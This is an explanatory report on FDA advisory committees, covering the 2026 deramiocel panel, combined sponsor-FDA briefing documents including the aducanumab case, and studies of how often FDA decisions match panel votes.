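Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, told the panel that parts of the FDA's document were "so hard to reconcile with what actually occurred." When FDA staff presented later, they answered some of the company's written arguments more fully than they had in their document. For example, they said their checks had found no sign of the uneven variation that Capricor had cited to justify using percentages. The company had compared the raw changes of patients with different starting scores, while the FDA had checked the variation that the model left unexplained. Members therefore heard conflicting answers to what sounded like the same technical question.

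The voting question also changed. In the draft, FDA staff asked whether the available evidence "from Study HOPE-3" provided substantial evidence of effectiveness for treating cardiomyopathy in Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The final version dropped those words, so members could take the earlier trial, HOPE-2, into account. But the final discussion topics dropped the draft's references to HOPE-2.

The question still covered only the heart, although the trial's primary endpoint was arm function. Capricor had argued in its document that HOPE-3 supported approval for both skeletal muscle and heart disease. RARE Daily's *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Against Effectiveness of Capricor's Duchenne Cell Therapy* (2026) noted that the panel considered a narrower use than the company had proposed, but the FDA's slides describe the resubmitted application as one for cardiomyopathy. A member who found the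 arm results convincing but the heart results weak had good reason to vote no.

The panel voted 9 to 3 that the evidence was not sufficient (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The majority emphasized that the heart and arm results were unstable under different assumptions about missing data and analysis (Meglio, 2026, *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Against Deramiocel for DMD Cardiomyopathy*). Panel members called the data "fragile" (Barrie, 2026, *FDA AdCom shuns Capricor’s DMD cell therapy amid data dispute*). These reasons closely match the FDA's second concern. Members may have taken that concern from the document or the presentation, or reached the same view by comparing the two sides' numbers.

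### The data integrity accusation

The FDA was due to decide on deramiocel by August 22. Capricor announced on November 20 that the agency had rejected the therapy again. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reported that the FDA, in a separate statement, accused the company of "serious data integrity violations," including breaches of the trial's blinding protocols and after-the-fact changes to the analysis plan. The agency said the violations had compromised the findings.

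Capricor described the rejection in milder terms, announcing that the FDA had identified "clinical deficiencies" and concluded that the data did not establish substantial evidence of effectiveness. The company had already defended its conduct in the July briefing document, saying that it had finalized every version of the plan before unblinding and that the people who chose percent change had no access to treatment assignments.

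The panel had received much of the factual basis for the accusation, but not the accusation itself. FDA staff wrote in their executive summary that Capricor had not followed its own blinding plan when it changed the analysis. Later in the document, they explained that the plan assigned the statistical work to a blinded team at an outside firm, Pentara, but Capricor had written versions 2.0 and 3.0 itself. Inspections of the company were still under way, and a preliminary review of its records showed that it had moved the statistical work in-house in October 2023.

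Staff also explained why formal blinding might not have been enough. Allergic-type reactions occurred in 42% of deramiocel patients and 15% of placebo patients, so someone looking at side effects might have guessed who was receiving the drug. The FDA's slides show an even larger difference in headaches linked to the treatment or its administration, which affected 32 of 53 deramiocel patients and 2 of 52 on placebo. Staff presented this as a risk, but did not say that anyone at Capricor had used side effects to guess the results.

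The text of the FDA's main slides covers possible partial unblinding but doesn't mention the inspections. One related dispute appears only in the backup slides, which speakers hold for questions. Capricor's document described a closed session in December 2023 at which the trial's independent monitoring board reviewed data from the first 30 patients to reach six months, to see whether the trial was worth continuing. According to the FDA's backup slide, the company itself made that decision, and the board did not review the interim results. The panel may never have seen this factual dispute.

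Paired briefing documents can expose a dispute about analysis fairly quickly because both sides have the data. Misconduct takes longer to establish because inspectors have to examine records that neither document reproduces. With the inspections unfinished, staff could give the panel only preliminary observations.

### When panels disagree with the staff

A panel can vote in favor of a product even when the FDA's briefing document is critical. Moderna's flu vaccine won unanimous support in June 2026 despite the staff's criticisms, but the panel wasn't necessarily rejecting their analysis. Members can accept that a study has shortcomings and still think the benefits outweigh the risks.

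In July 2026, another panel narrowly supported allowing pharmacies to compound certain peptides (short chains of amino acids), despite warnings from FDA staff. Compounding pharmacies prepare drugs themselves instead of selling approved products, so these panels have no ordinary sponsor seeking approval. Pharmacies, doctors or trade groups can nominate an ingredient for the list that compounders may use, and FDA staff evaluate it. Supporters can argue their case, but they don't have to produce the kind of trial evidence that a drug company would. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how a panel votes when it has two full accounts of the same data.

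The closest comparison is with RP1, Replimune's melanoma treatment. The same committee backed it 10 to 3 the day after voting against deramiocel, although FDA staff had criticized the evidence for both. The products, diseases and voting questions differed, so comparing the votes can't show how much the documents influenced either result. But a member who deferred to the FDA's reviewers would probably have voted no both times.

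## What happens when the two documents are merged into one?

Comparing two separate briefing documents takes work. For deramiocel, for example, a panel member had to match passages in two long documents about the same trial to compare the sponsor's results with the agency's.

The FDA's cancer reviewers have tried to spare panels the work of comparing two documents by using a combined briefing document, in which the sponsor and the FDA take turns discussing each subject. The agency's neurology office used the same format in November 2020 for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and some panel members complained that they had trouble telling the FDA's view from the company's.

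### How the format works for cancer drugs

The combined document resembles the Assessment Aid, a template for reviewing cancer drug applications in which FDA reviewers add their conclusions to the sponsor's analysis, keeping the two visibly separate. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Assessment Aid May Spell The End Of Dueling Advisory Committee* (2018) raised the possibility that panels would get a similar document. The FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence first tried the combined document at a panel on December 17, 2019. By December 2024, it had used the format for 13 products or topics at eight meetings, according to the FDA's web page on the initiative, *Project Point/Counterpoint*.

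In draft guidance published that month, the FDA (2024) argued that separate documents repeat basics such as trial design and eligibility criteria, and that members may have to switch between them to find each side's position on an issue. Both complaints are fair, but the agency wrote only that merging "may provide efficiencies" and cited no test of whether panels understand a combined document better.

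A sponsor starts the process by telling the FDA that it is interested in a merged document. The agency sends a blank template within two weeks of deciding that the product will go to a panel. The sponsor then fills in its sections, which are limited to 35 pages, including tables and figures, plus 20 pages of appendices. Replimune's separate document on RP1 was about 57 pages before references, so under these limits the company would have had to move much of its case into appendices.

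The sponsor submits its part at least eight weeks before the meeting, roughly three and a half weeks earlier than it would submit a separate document. FDA reviewers finish their review of the application and then add their assessment in separate sections. They do not edit the sponsor's text, and they explain any disagreements with it in their own sections. The two sides do not discuss the document while they are writing it, although the sponsor can ask how to fill in the template. The sponsor first sees the FDA's part when the whole document is final, and by then it can no longer change its own part.

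A combined document still gives the FDA the last word and makes it more prominent, because the FDA can object under every heading and the sponsor has no space to reply. With separate documents, the sponsor can at least make its whole case before the reader turns to the FDA's objections.

### An example from 2026

The FDA's cancer panel reviewed AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant on April 30, 2026. The company wanted doctors to switch patients to it as soon as a blood test found a mutation linked to resistance, before scans showed the cancer growing. The combined document (FDA, 2026) begins with the company's proposed use for the drug, but the next section, on the purpose of the meeting, opens with "The FDA's Position." There, agency staff acknowledged the trial had met its primary endpoint. Patients who switched went a median of 16 months before their cancer progressed or they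 died, compared with 9.2 months for those who stayed on their existing treatment.

Staff then explained why they doubted that this helped patients. The trial did not compare switching early with switching when the cancer grew, because patients in the control group could not cross over to camizestrant at that point. Members who read the document in order saw this objection before the company's account of the disease and the trial.

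Merging also requires somebody to write the shared background. FDA's *Combined Food and Drug Administration and Sponsor Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Briefing* (2024), the notice announcing the guidance, says the merged document will include "an objective description of the data." The sponsor apparently writes most of that description, since FDA staff only add separate sections afterwards. A slanted account can therefore stay in the text with FDA's objection beneath it.

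The errata to the camizestrant document, also published by the FDA (2026), show this happening on a small scale. AstraZeneca's title for one figure implied that it showed patients whose mutation doctors detected during their first treatment. FDA staff objected that, outside trials, doctors test for the mutation once that treatment has stopped helping. This mattered because the company was proposing to act before the treatment stopped helping. AstraZeneca corrected the title, and FDA staff replaced their objection with a statement agreeing with the correction.

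Staff had also written that they "cautioned" the company that its strategy would need justification, and they changed this to say that they had requested a rationale. The FDA posted these corrections two days before the meeting, so members could see them before voting. Separate documents can also have errata, but a claim and an objection to it are easier to reconcile when they appear on nearby pages.

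### How often the FDA uses it now

The guidance was still a draft as of July 2026, according to the FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*, a list that included guidance from May 2026.

At a panel meeting in April 2024, Richard Pazdur, then the head of the oncology center, called the combined format the new default and warned sponsors that declined it to be ready to explain why, according to Citeline's *US FDA Expects Joint AdComm Briefing Document, Oncology Chief Says*. But the draft guidance eight months later made the format only an option.

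Sponsors seem to have a choice. At the cancer panel's meeting in May 2025, Genentech and UroGen had combined documents with the FDA, while Janssen and Pfizer wrote separate ones, according to the FDA's *May 20-21, 2025* (2025) page. In July 2025 the FDA issued its own briefing document on GlaxoSmithKline's myeloma drug Blenrep. In April 2026 the agency used the combined format for two AstraZeneca drugs, camizestrant and capivasertib, as FDA (2026) errata for capivasertib show. Across the three meetings, four of the seven products had combined documents.

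Even for cancer products, the format depends on which committee meets. RP1, for example, went to the cell and gene therapy committee with separate documents.

### The aducanumab panel

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Biogen stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee's interim analysis indicated that neither was likely to succeed.

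When Biogen analyzed the fuller data, the two trials had conflicting results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale. The Associated Press' *FDA panel reviews 1st new Alzheimer's drug in 2 decades* (2020) noted that the practical meaning of this difference was unclear. In ENGAGE, the high dose did not help.

The combined briefing document gave the panel a favorable reading of this conflict. The FDA held that ENGAGE did not undermine EMERGE, because ENGAGE might have failed because of an uneven share of patients who declined quickly and changes to the dosing rules partway through. The agency's statistical reviewers disagreed and called for a new trial, according to a summary accompanying Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab Advisory Committee Will Test US FDA's 'Substantial Evidence' Flexibility*.

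The document also described the evidence from one trial as "exceptionally persuasive," according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Controversial Biogen Alzheimer’s drug faces FDA panel* (2020). Biogen's shares soared after the document's release.

The panel met on November 6, 2020. Its 11 voting members answered four questions. Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) gave the results:

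| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, a smaller early trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

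The order of the questions favored the drug. For the first vote, members had to set aside ENGAGE, a failed trial of the same treatment. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) does not give ENGAGE its own discussion until question 7, after three of the four votes.

Members objected to this framing as well as to the evidence. Some also found the integrated document hard to use because they struggled to separate the FDA's perspective from Biogen's, according to Oakes (2020) in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. Citeline's *Aducanumab Panel Pushes Back On Rosy FDA Outlook* also described members as skeptical of the agency's favorable presentation of the data.

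The combined document did not persuade the panel. Ten of the 11 members rejected the argument that Biogen and the FDA's neurology office both made, and nobody voted for it. The combined document may have made members more suspicious than separate ones would have, but there is no way to test this.

### Approval after a negative vote

For nine months the FDA considered aducanumab for traditional approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. On April 7, 2021, an internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavorable feedback. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA approved the drug on June 7, using the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate.

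Neither the panel nor the internal council had considered that route. Billy Dunn, who ran the neurology office, had told the panel in November that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy." FDA guidance from 2018, still current at the time, stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The panel's third vote did not settle that question, because a member could accept that aducanumab changed the biology of the disease and still doubt that the change would help anyone think or remember better.

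The agency later explained that it had relied on data from three anti-amyloid drugs, some of which were not available when the panel met. New evidence is a good reason to change one's mind, but it was also a reason to consult the panel again, which the law did not require. On the day of the approval, Dunn (2021) thanked the panel for its "candid discussion and feedback" in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. Three panel members resigned in protest within weeks.

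### How the FDA and Biogen wrote the document

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce investigated for 18 months, and their staffs reviewed more than 500,000 pages of records. They published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), which refers to the drug by its brand name. Politicians sponsored the investigation, but much of the report relies on an internal review that the FDA completed in May 2021 and did not publish.

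Biogen and the FDA began collaborating long before the briefing document. In June 2019, they agreed to jointly analyze the data from the stopped trials. Over the following year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The exact number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a complete record.

FDA staff and Biogen then worked on the briefing document for several months. FDA staff helped Biogen prepare its sections and gave the company drafts of the agency's own responses. On October 9, 2020, they asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted for its response into the company's section, where it appeared in the final version. A panel member would have taken that paragraph for Biogen's argument, although an FDA employee had written it.

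Labels alone cannot keep two accounts separate. The aducanumab document, much like the cancer documents, had sections labeled as Biogen's and sections labeled as FDA responses. But readers could not rely on the labels to tell who had written the text, and Biogen could write its sections knowing what the FDA's response would be.

The FDA's statisticians had less access to the drafting than Biogen did. Their division had joined the early work on the data, and in September 2019 its reviewer told colleagues that Biogen had not met the standard of substantial evidence. From around October, after the division had raised concerns, it received no more invitations to the joint working group. It learned there would be a combined document only when a draft arrived two or three days before comments were due, at least a month after others had started writing.

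In October 2020 Dunn decided there was no time to resolve the disagreement without postponing the panel. Dunn recalled meeting the statistical division's leaders about it shortly before the document was due, but the division's director recalled no such meeting.

The neurology staff made several changes in response to the statisticians' comments. Even so, the FDA's internal reviewers found that the document did not give the two divisions' views equal weight and seemed to lean toward approval, and they concluded that a joint document was "not an appropriate approach in this instance." Officials from the FDA's cancer office, which had used the format nine times, told the reviewers that they would have hesitated to use it when FDA staff disagreed among themselves.

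### The FDA's defense

The same internal review defended most of what the agency had done. It found no evidence that the contacts with Biogen before the application were "anything but appropriate in this situation." Alzheimer's disease had no treatment that slowed its course, and Dunn thought EMERGE might be "a home run." The review concluded that working closely with a company in those circumstances was consistent with FDA policy. The agency's clinical and statistical reviewers acknowledged, however, that the extent of the collaboration was atypical.

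The House committees replied that the FDA had agreed to collaborate in June 2019, before anyone had done the analyses needed to understand the results. They said the agency's main questions about the data remained unresolved until the end of September.

One can accept the FDA's argument about the early contacts and still object to the briefing document. Helping a company make sense of two interrupted trials could benefit patients, especially if the alternative was to abandon a drug that worked. But staff who have spent a year developing an analysis with a sponsor are badly placed to write an independent account of it. Separate documents would not have solved that problem, because the neurology office would probably have written a favorable one, and the panel would have received two documents with much the same argument.

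### What the later guidance changed

The internal review recommended using joint documents "only when there is a unified FDA perspective on the data." In July 2021, the FDA planned to develop best practices for joint documents and for handling scientific disagreement, but in August 2022 it told the House committees that it was still carrying out the recommendations. The committees' report called for a formal protocol.

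The draft guidance of December 2024 supplied one for cancer drugs. Citeline described it as seemingly aimed at distinguishing the cancer format from the aducanumab document, and the differences are large:

| Feature | Aducanumab, 2020 | Draft guidance, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor's sections | Written with FDA direction, including a paragraph by FDA staff | Written by the sponsor, with no FDA edits |
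| Contact during writing | Several months of exchanged drafts | None, apart from questions about the template |
| Sponsor's view of FDA text | Saw drafts | Sees it only when final |
| FDA's assessment | Drafted alongside the sponsor's sections | Added after the FDA completes its independent review |
| Joint analysis before the application | A year of working-group meetings | No rule |
| Disagreement among FDA staff | Unresolved, with statisticians consulted late | No rule |

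The first four changes would have prevented the worst problems in the drafting. Biogen would not have seen the FDA's responses early, and the FDA could not have moved its own paragraph into Biogen's section.

The last two rows are less reassuring. The guidance governs contact only while the briefing document is being written, so a company and a review office could still spend a year building an analysis together and then write their sections separately. It also doesn't require FDA staff to agree among themselves, a condition the internal review considered essential. The cancer office may apply that condition anyway, given what its officials told the reviewers, but a sponsor or panel member could not learn of it from the guidance.

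The guidance also covers only cancer products, but a sponsor in another field can ask its FDA review division about using a combined document. Caleb Alexander has called the format risky because of his experience on the aducanumab panel, according to Citeline.

### Disagreement inside the FDA

A combined document has a space under each heading for "The FDA's Position," which implies that the agency has only one, even though members of a review team can disagree about the same trial as sharply as the agency and a sponsor do. With aducanumab, the deepest disagreement was between two groups of FDA staff, one of which agreed with Biogen.

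The panel learned about that dispute because the package included the statistical reviewers' dissent. Without it, members would have had favorable accounts from Biogen and the neurology office, but no written case against the drug from anyone who had worked through the full data. The panel's final vote was much closer to the statisticians' view than to Biogen's or the neurology office's.

The internal review's remedy, to use joint documents only when the FDA is united, addresses just part of the problem, because a separate FDA document can also present one office's view as the agency's. Requiring unity might even make matters worse if managers who want a joint document press reviewers to settle their differences before the panel has seen them. A more direct safeguard would be to let dissenting reviewers write a section under their own names in either format.

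The dispute continued after the panel met. In April 2021, the heads of the FDA's drug, biologics and oncology centers supported accelerated approval for aducanumab. The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. The panel's outside experts had no chance to comment on that disagreement because nobody had asked them about accelerated approval.

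The FDA handled that question more openly in March 2023, when the same committee considered tofersen, another Biogen drug, for a rare inherited form of the nerve disease ALS. Tofersen had missed its trial's primary endpoint, but it lowered the level of neurofilament light, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. The FDA asked the panel whether that reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and all nine members said yes. It also asked whether the evidence as a whole convincingly showed that the drug worked. Three members said yes, five said no and one abstained. The agency granted accelerated approval the following month, based on the reduction in neurofilament light.

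## How often do panel votes match the FDA's decisions?

The FDA usually follows its panels' advice. In the main studies, the agency's later action matched the panel's majority vote in 78% to 88% of cases, a share researchers call concordance. Its approval of aducanumab, after a vote in which no panelist supported the drug, was therefore unusual.

### The main studies

The largest comparison, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), covered 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which panels voted on drugs or devices. It found that the FDA's action differed from the panel's vote in 22% of them.

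*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 drug-panel meetings from 2010 to 2021. Many meetings had no vote on a regulatory question, and some votes were tied or superseded by a later vote. Of the 298 votes that remained, 262 matched the FDA's action.

Two smaller studies cover other periods. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines 88 drug meetings. *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes* (Ma, Singh and colleagues) examines 63 votes from 2001 to 2010 on the direct question of whether the FDA should approve a new product.

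| Study | Period | Votes compared | Products | Cutoff for the FDA's action | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 63 | Drugs | Not stated | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 | Drugs and devices | One year after the vote | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 | Drugs | November 30, 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 | Drugs | One year after the vote | 85% |

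Some of the variation comes from how the studies treat tied votes. Chaudhry and colleagues counted three ties as mismatches, while Daval and colleagues excluded ties. Without the ties, Chaudhry's figure would be 75 of 85, or 88%.

The overall figure from Zhang and colleagues combines drugs and devices, so it doesn't show whether device panels match the FDA's decisions as often as drug panels do. The rates might differ because a device panel normally votes three times on a product, and a researcher has to choose which vote to compare with the FDA's decision.

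### What the rates mean

The sample from Ma and colleagues is small enough to work through in full:

| | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel endorsed | 43 | 6 | 49 |
| Panel did not endorse | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 45 | 18 | 63 |

Votes and decisions matched in 55 of 63 cases (87%). The FDA approved 43 of the 49 drugs that won a panel's support (88%). After a vote without majority support, it withheld approval in 12 of 14 cases (86%).

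The rates are different when the drugs are grouped by the FDA's decision. Panels had endorsed 43 of the 45 drugs the FDA approved (96%) and had not endorsed 12 of the 18 it did not approve (67%). Ma and colleagues call these figures sensitivity and specificity, treating the panel as a test that predicts approval.

In this sample, the FDA followed 86% of negative votes, a rate that is easy to confuse with the 67% figure. Daval and colleagues also report a figure of 67%, but theirs is the share of negative votes that the FDA followed.

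Some of the 87% match would be expected by chance, because both panels and the FDA favor most of the drugs that reach this stage. Predicting approval every time would have been right in 45 of 63 cases, or 71%. If votes and decisions had been unrelated but had the same totals, about 39 cases would have matched. Panels did clearly better than either. However, the 86% match for negative votes is based on only 14 votes, and one more approval among them would have lowered it to 79%.

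These 63 votes also cover only about a third of the 190 meetings that panels held on original applications in that decade. Members voted on some other question at 70 of the meetings and did not vote at 57.

### Is the FDA stricter or more lenient than its panels?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the FDA tends to be more cautious than its panels. Of the 83 disagreements they found, the agency was stricter in 62 and more lenient in 21 (Brennan, 2019, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*). Daval and colleagues found the reverse for new drugs. The FDA was more lenient in 20 disagreements and stricter in five.

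Most of the contradiction comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year of the vote. Daval and colleagues followed every drug until November 2022, more than seven years after the vote on average. But they also reported results at one year, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Votes on new products | FDA stricter | FDA more lenient |
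| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, at one year | 48 | 8 |
| Daval and colleagues, at one year | 22 | 8 |
| Daval and colleagues, in November 2022 | 5 | 20 |

Both studies found that, at one year, the FDA was stricter than the panel in most disagreements. The FDA later approved many of the drugs it had held back, including at least 29 of the 48 products in the older study. It also approved some drugs that panels had voted against.

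Under this measure, a drug can go from unapproved to approved but not back, because a later withdrawal doesn't erase an approval. The longer researchers wait, the more the FDA will seem to agree with positive votes and disagree with negative ones. In the study by Daval and colleagues, agreement with positive votes on new drugs rose from 85% at one year to 97% by November 2022, while agreement with negative votes fell from 88% to 67%. Overall agreement rose only from 86% to 88%.

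Follow-up time does not explain the whole difference between the two studies. The older one also included devices, began two years earlier and used a different method to code votes. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reports that McCormack's study of drug panels from 2010 to 2015 also found the FDA stricter in 81% of disagreements. That study was published in 2018, so it could not have included the later approvals either.

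The ratio of 62 to 21 also exaggerates the FDA's caution, because panels cast far more favorable votes than unfavorable ones. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter after 23% of favorable recommendations and more lenient after 19% of unfavorable ones. The gap between these rates was probably wider for approvals alone, since 12 of the 21 lenient decisions were about safety measures such as new warnings.

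In the older study, the FDA agreed with panels least often on safety votes. Its action differed from the panel's advice in 13 of 27 cases, and in 12 of those it had not taken the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who followed cases for longer, found only three mismatches among 26 safety votes. Some of that gap could arise because the studies covered different cases, but the FDA may also take longer than a year to change a label.

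### When a later approval overrules the panel

Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. In 700 days a company can run another trial or reanalyze its data, so the FDA may approve a drug on evidence that the panel never saw. Such an approval would count as a disagreement even if every panel member would have voted yes on the new evidence.

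The FDA can ask a panel to vote again on the same drug, but it rarely does. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes in 12 years, all on new drugs. In six of them, the panel changed its vote from no to yes. The FDA approved all eight drugs after the second vote.

A panel vote can be labeled discordant with the FDA's decision even when the agency mostly followed the panel's advice. In 2021 a panel advised the FDA to defer a decision on pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer until more trial results were available. The FDA waited for the results and then approved that use. It did what the panel asked, apart from not reconvening it, yet Daval and colleagues discuss the case among their discordant votes.

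In 2019 a panel voted 8 to 5 to delay approval of selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it that July without waiting, but it had more evidence than the panel did. According to MedCity News, the agency relied partly on confidential early data from the larger trial, and one panel member objected that it should have waited until those data were public.

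Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, drew a stronger conclusion from the gap between 97% and 67%, writing that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs" (quoted in Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). Kanter added that this would not necessarily be a fault if it reflected the public's wish for faster access to treatments rather than the influence of drug companies.

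At one year, the FDA had followed positive and negative votes about equally often, which weakens this argument. Kanter may still be right that the agency treats a negative vote as a list of problems for the sponsor to fix. But the same pattern would appear if the FDA applied its usual standard each time a sponsor came back with better evidence.

The FDA seldom directly contradicts a panel's vote. The consulting firm 3D Communications counted six approvals after negative votes from 2017 through 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

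### How researchers turn a meeting into one vote

A panel may vote on several questions in a day, but each concordance study needs one answer per meeting. Audrey Zhang, lead author of the 2019 study, told Brennan that this meant choosing a single question on efficacy, safety or approval, and leaving out any hesitation members expressed along with their votes.

Daval and colleagues gave priority to questions about approval or the balance of benefits and risks. When a panel voted on several uses of a drug, they counted the meeting as positive if at least one vote was favorable. They could not systematically compare the uses that panels supported with the uses that the FDA approved, so if a panel endorsed a drug for a broad group of patients and the FDA approved it for a much narrower one, they would still count this as a match.

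Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its panels more often when panel members were divided. They found no link between FDA disagreement and members' conflicts of interest, the views of public speakers, or media coverage. Most votes are not close, however. In the sample from Ma and colleagues, at least two-thirds of the members voted the same way in 87% of cases. The high overall match rate therefore comes largely from votes with a clear majority, and it is a poor guide to what the FDA will do after a vote of 7 to 6.

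### Agreement is not influence

The FDA and its panels could agree 88% of the time even if the agency ignored every vote, because panel members and FDA managers look at mostly the same trials, and strong results should persuade both. Daval and colleagues suggest three explanations for the agreement: panels often convince the FDA, panels accurately predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or the FDA organizes meetings to favor the decision it wants.

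Very little research estimates how much panel votes influence the FDA, as opposed to how often the two agree. Forrest and colleagues screened more than 10,000 records for studies of what influences FDA approvals besides clinical evidence, and found 15 that qualified. Only one of these, by Lavertu and Weimer in 2011, set out to estimate the influence of panel votes.

Lavertu and Weimer used data from 1997 to 2006 to model whether the FDA consulted a panel, whether it approved the product, and how long it took. Approval was more likely and came faster when a larger share of the panel voted in favor, controlling for factors such as a drug's novelty and the activity of interest groups. This is better evidence of influence than a concordance rate, but statistical controls can't fully capture how convincing a trial was. If some drugs had better data than the controls could measure, both the panel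 and the FDA would have favored them for that reason.

Concordance is even less informative about briefing documents, because it compares only panel votes and FDA decisions. No published study appears to have coded the position in the FDA's briefing document and compared it with the panel's vote. None of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed did so. The closest work may be *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), but it covers disagreements among FDA staff over new drugs, not between staff and panels.

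In July 2026, for example, the FDA followed the panel votes on both deramiocel and RP1. A concordance study would count these as two matches, without showing that one panel had agreed with the staff's criticism and the other had supported the product despite it.

Nobody knows how often panels side with the FDA's briefing document over the sponsor's. Even if votes usually agreed with the FDA's document, that would be hard to interpret, because good reviewers and good outside experts should often reach the same conclusion independently.

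### Which cases reach a panel

How often votes match decisions also depends on which applications the FDA sends to panels. Lavertu and Weimer found that the agency was more likely to consult a panel when a drug was new, when the political stakes were higher, and when it had less capacity of its own. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, said that the agency often asks panels to help settle disagreements among its staff (KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*).

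If panels get mostly hard cases, the published rates probably understate how often outside experts would agree with the FDA on ordinary applications. But the agency can also call a panel for political cover when it expects support for a decision it already favors, which would raise the published rates. Both effects may be present, and no one has measured how large either one is.

Ma and colleagues argued that the FDA was not disproportionately sending panels clear approvals or clear rejections, because panels endorsed 78% of the drugs in the study's sample, close to the roughly 75% of applications that the FDA approves. This is weak evidence, since a mixture of obvious successes and obvious failures could produce the same average as a set of difficult cases.

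The FDA also chooses many of the people who vote. Half of the voting members in Chaudhry and colleagues' sample were temporary appointees. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's later action in 88% of meetings, compared with 81% for permanent members, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When the majority of temporary members disagreed with the FDA, they had favored putting the drug on the market or keeping it there in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for permanent members.

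### The decline in panel meetings

Panels once reviewed a large and growing share of the new drugs that the FDA approved. Ma and colleagues reported that this share rose from 33% in 2001–2005 to 41% in 2006–2010. Public Citizen, using figures from an earlier study by Daval and colleagues, reported that it reached 55% in 2010 and 59% in 2011, then fell to 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021.

That earlier study covered 482 new drugs approved from 2010 through 2021, of which 114 had gone to a panel. Ten of those 114 had received a negative vote (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). The 2023 study had 20 approvals after negative votes, twice as many, probably because it included new versions and combinations of older medicines, such as hydrocodone and paroxetine.

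The number of drug-panel meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Daval and colleagues thought the pandemic might have contributed, but noted that the FDA could replace in-person meetings with virtual ones fairly easily. Other possible reasons are the cost of preparing for a meeting and a greater reliance on the agency's own reviewers. Meetings without a regulatory vote fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021, so a larger share of meetings included such a vote.

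The researchers questioned whether the FDA had stable criteria for referring drugs to panels, and urged it to publish some. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the agency skipped a panel because the evidence was clear or because it did not want advice.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The FDA held 38 advisory committee meetings in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). In April 2025 the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to organize them. The FDA also canceled planned meetings. It told Sydnexis, a company with a treatment for nearsightedness, to prepare for a September panel. In August, after Sydnexis had spent millions of dollars preparing, the FDA said it no longer needed the meeting, and in October it rejected the drug.

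That September George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency would like to stop holding panels on individual drugs. He said the panels took a lot of work, and he considered them redundant because the FDA had begun publishing its rejection letters. Panels would instead discuss general questions, such as which endpoint to use in trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, replied that a letter explains a decision after the FDA has made it, while a panel lets outsiders advise beforehand. Lurie has the better argument. When the FDA published its 2025 letter rejecting deramiocel, Capricor published a response. The public could then read both sides, but the FDA had already decided, and no group of independent experts had questioned either side.

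The agency's leaders also held a different kind of meeting, with experts they picked themselves. Diana Zuckerman, who runs the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, attended one on hormone replacement therapy in July 2025 and told KFF Health News that the public had no chance to review materials or comment on them.

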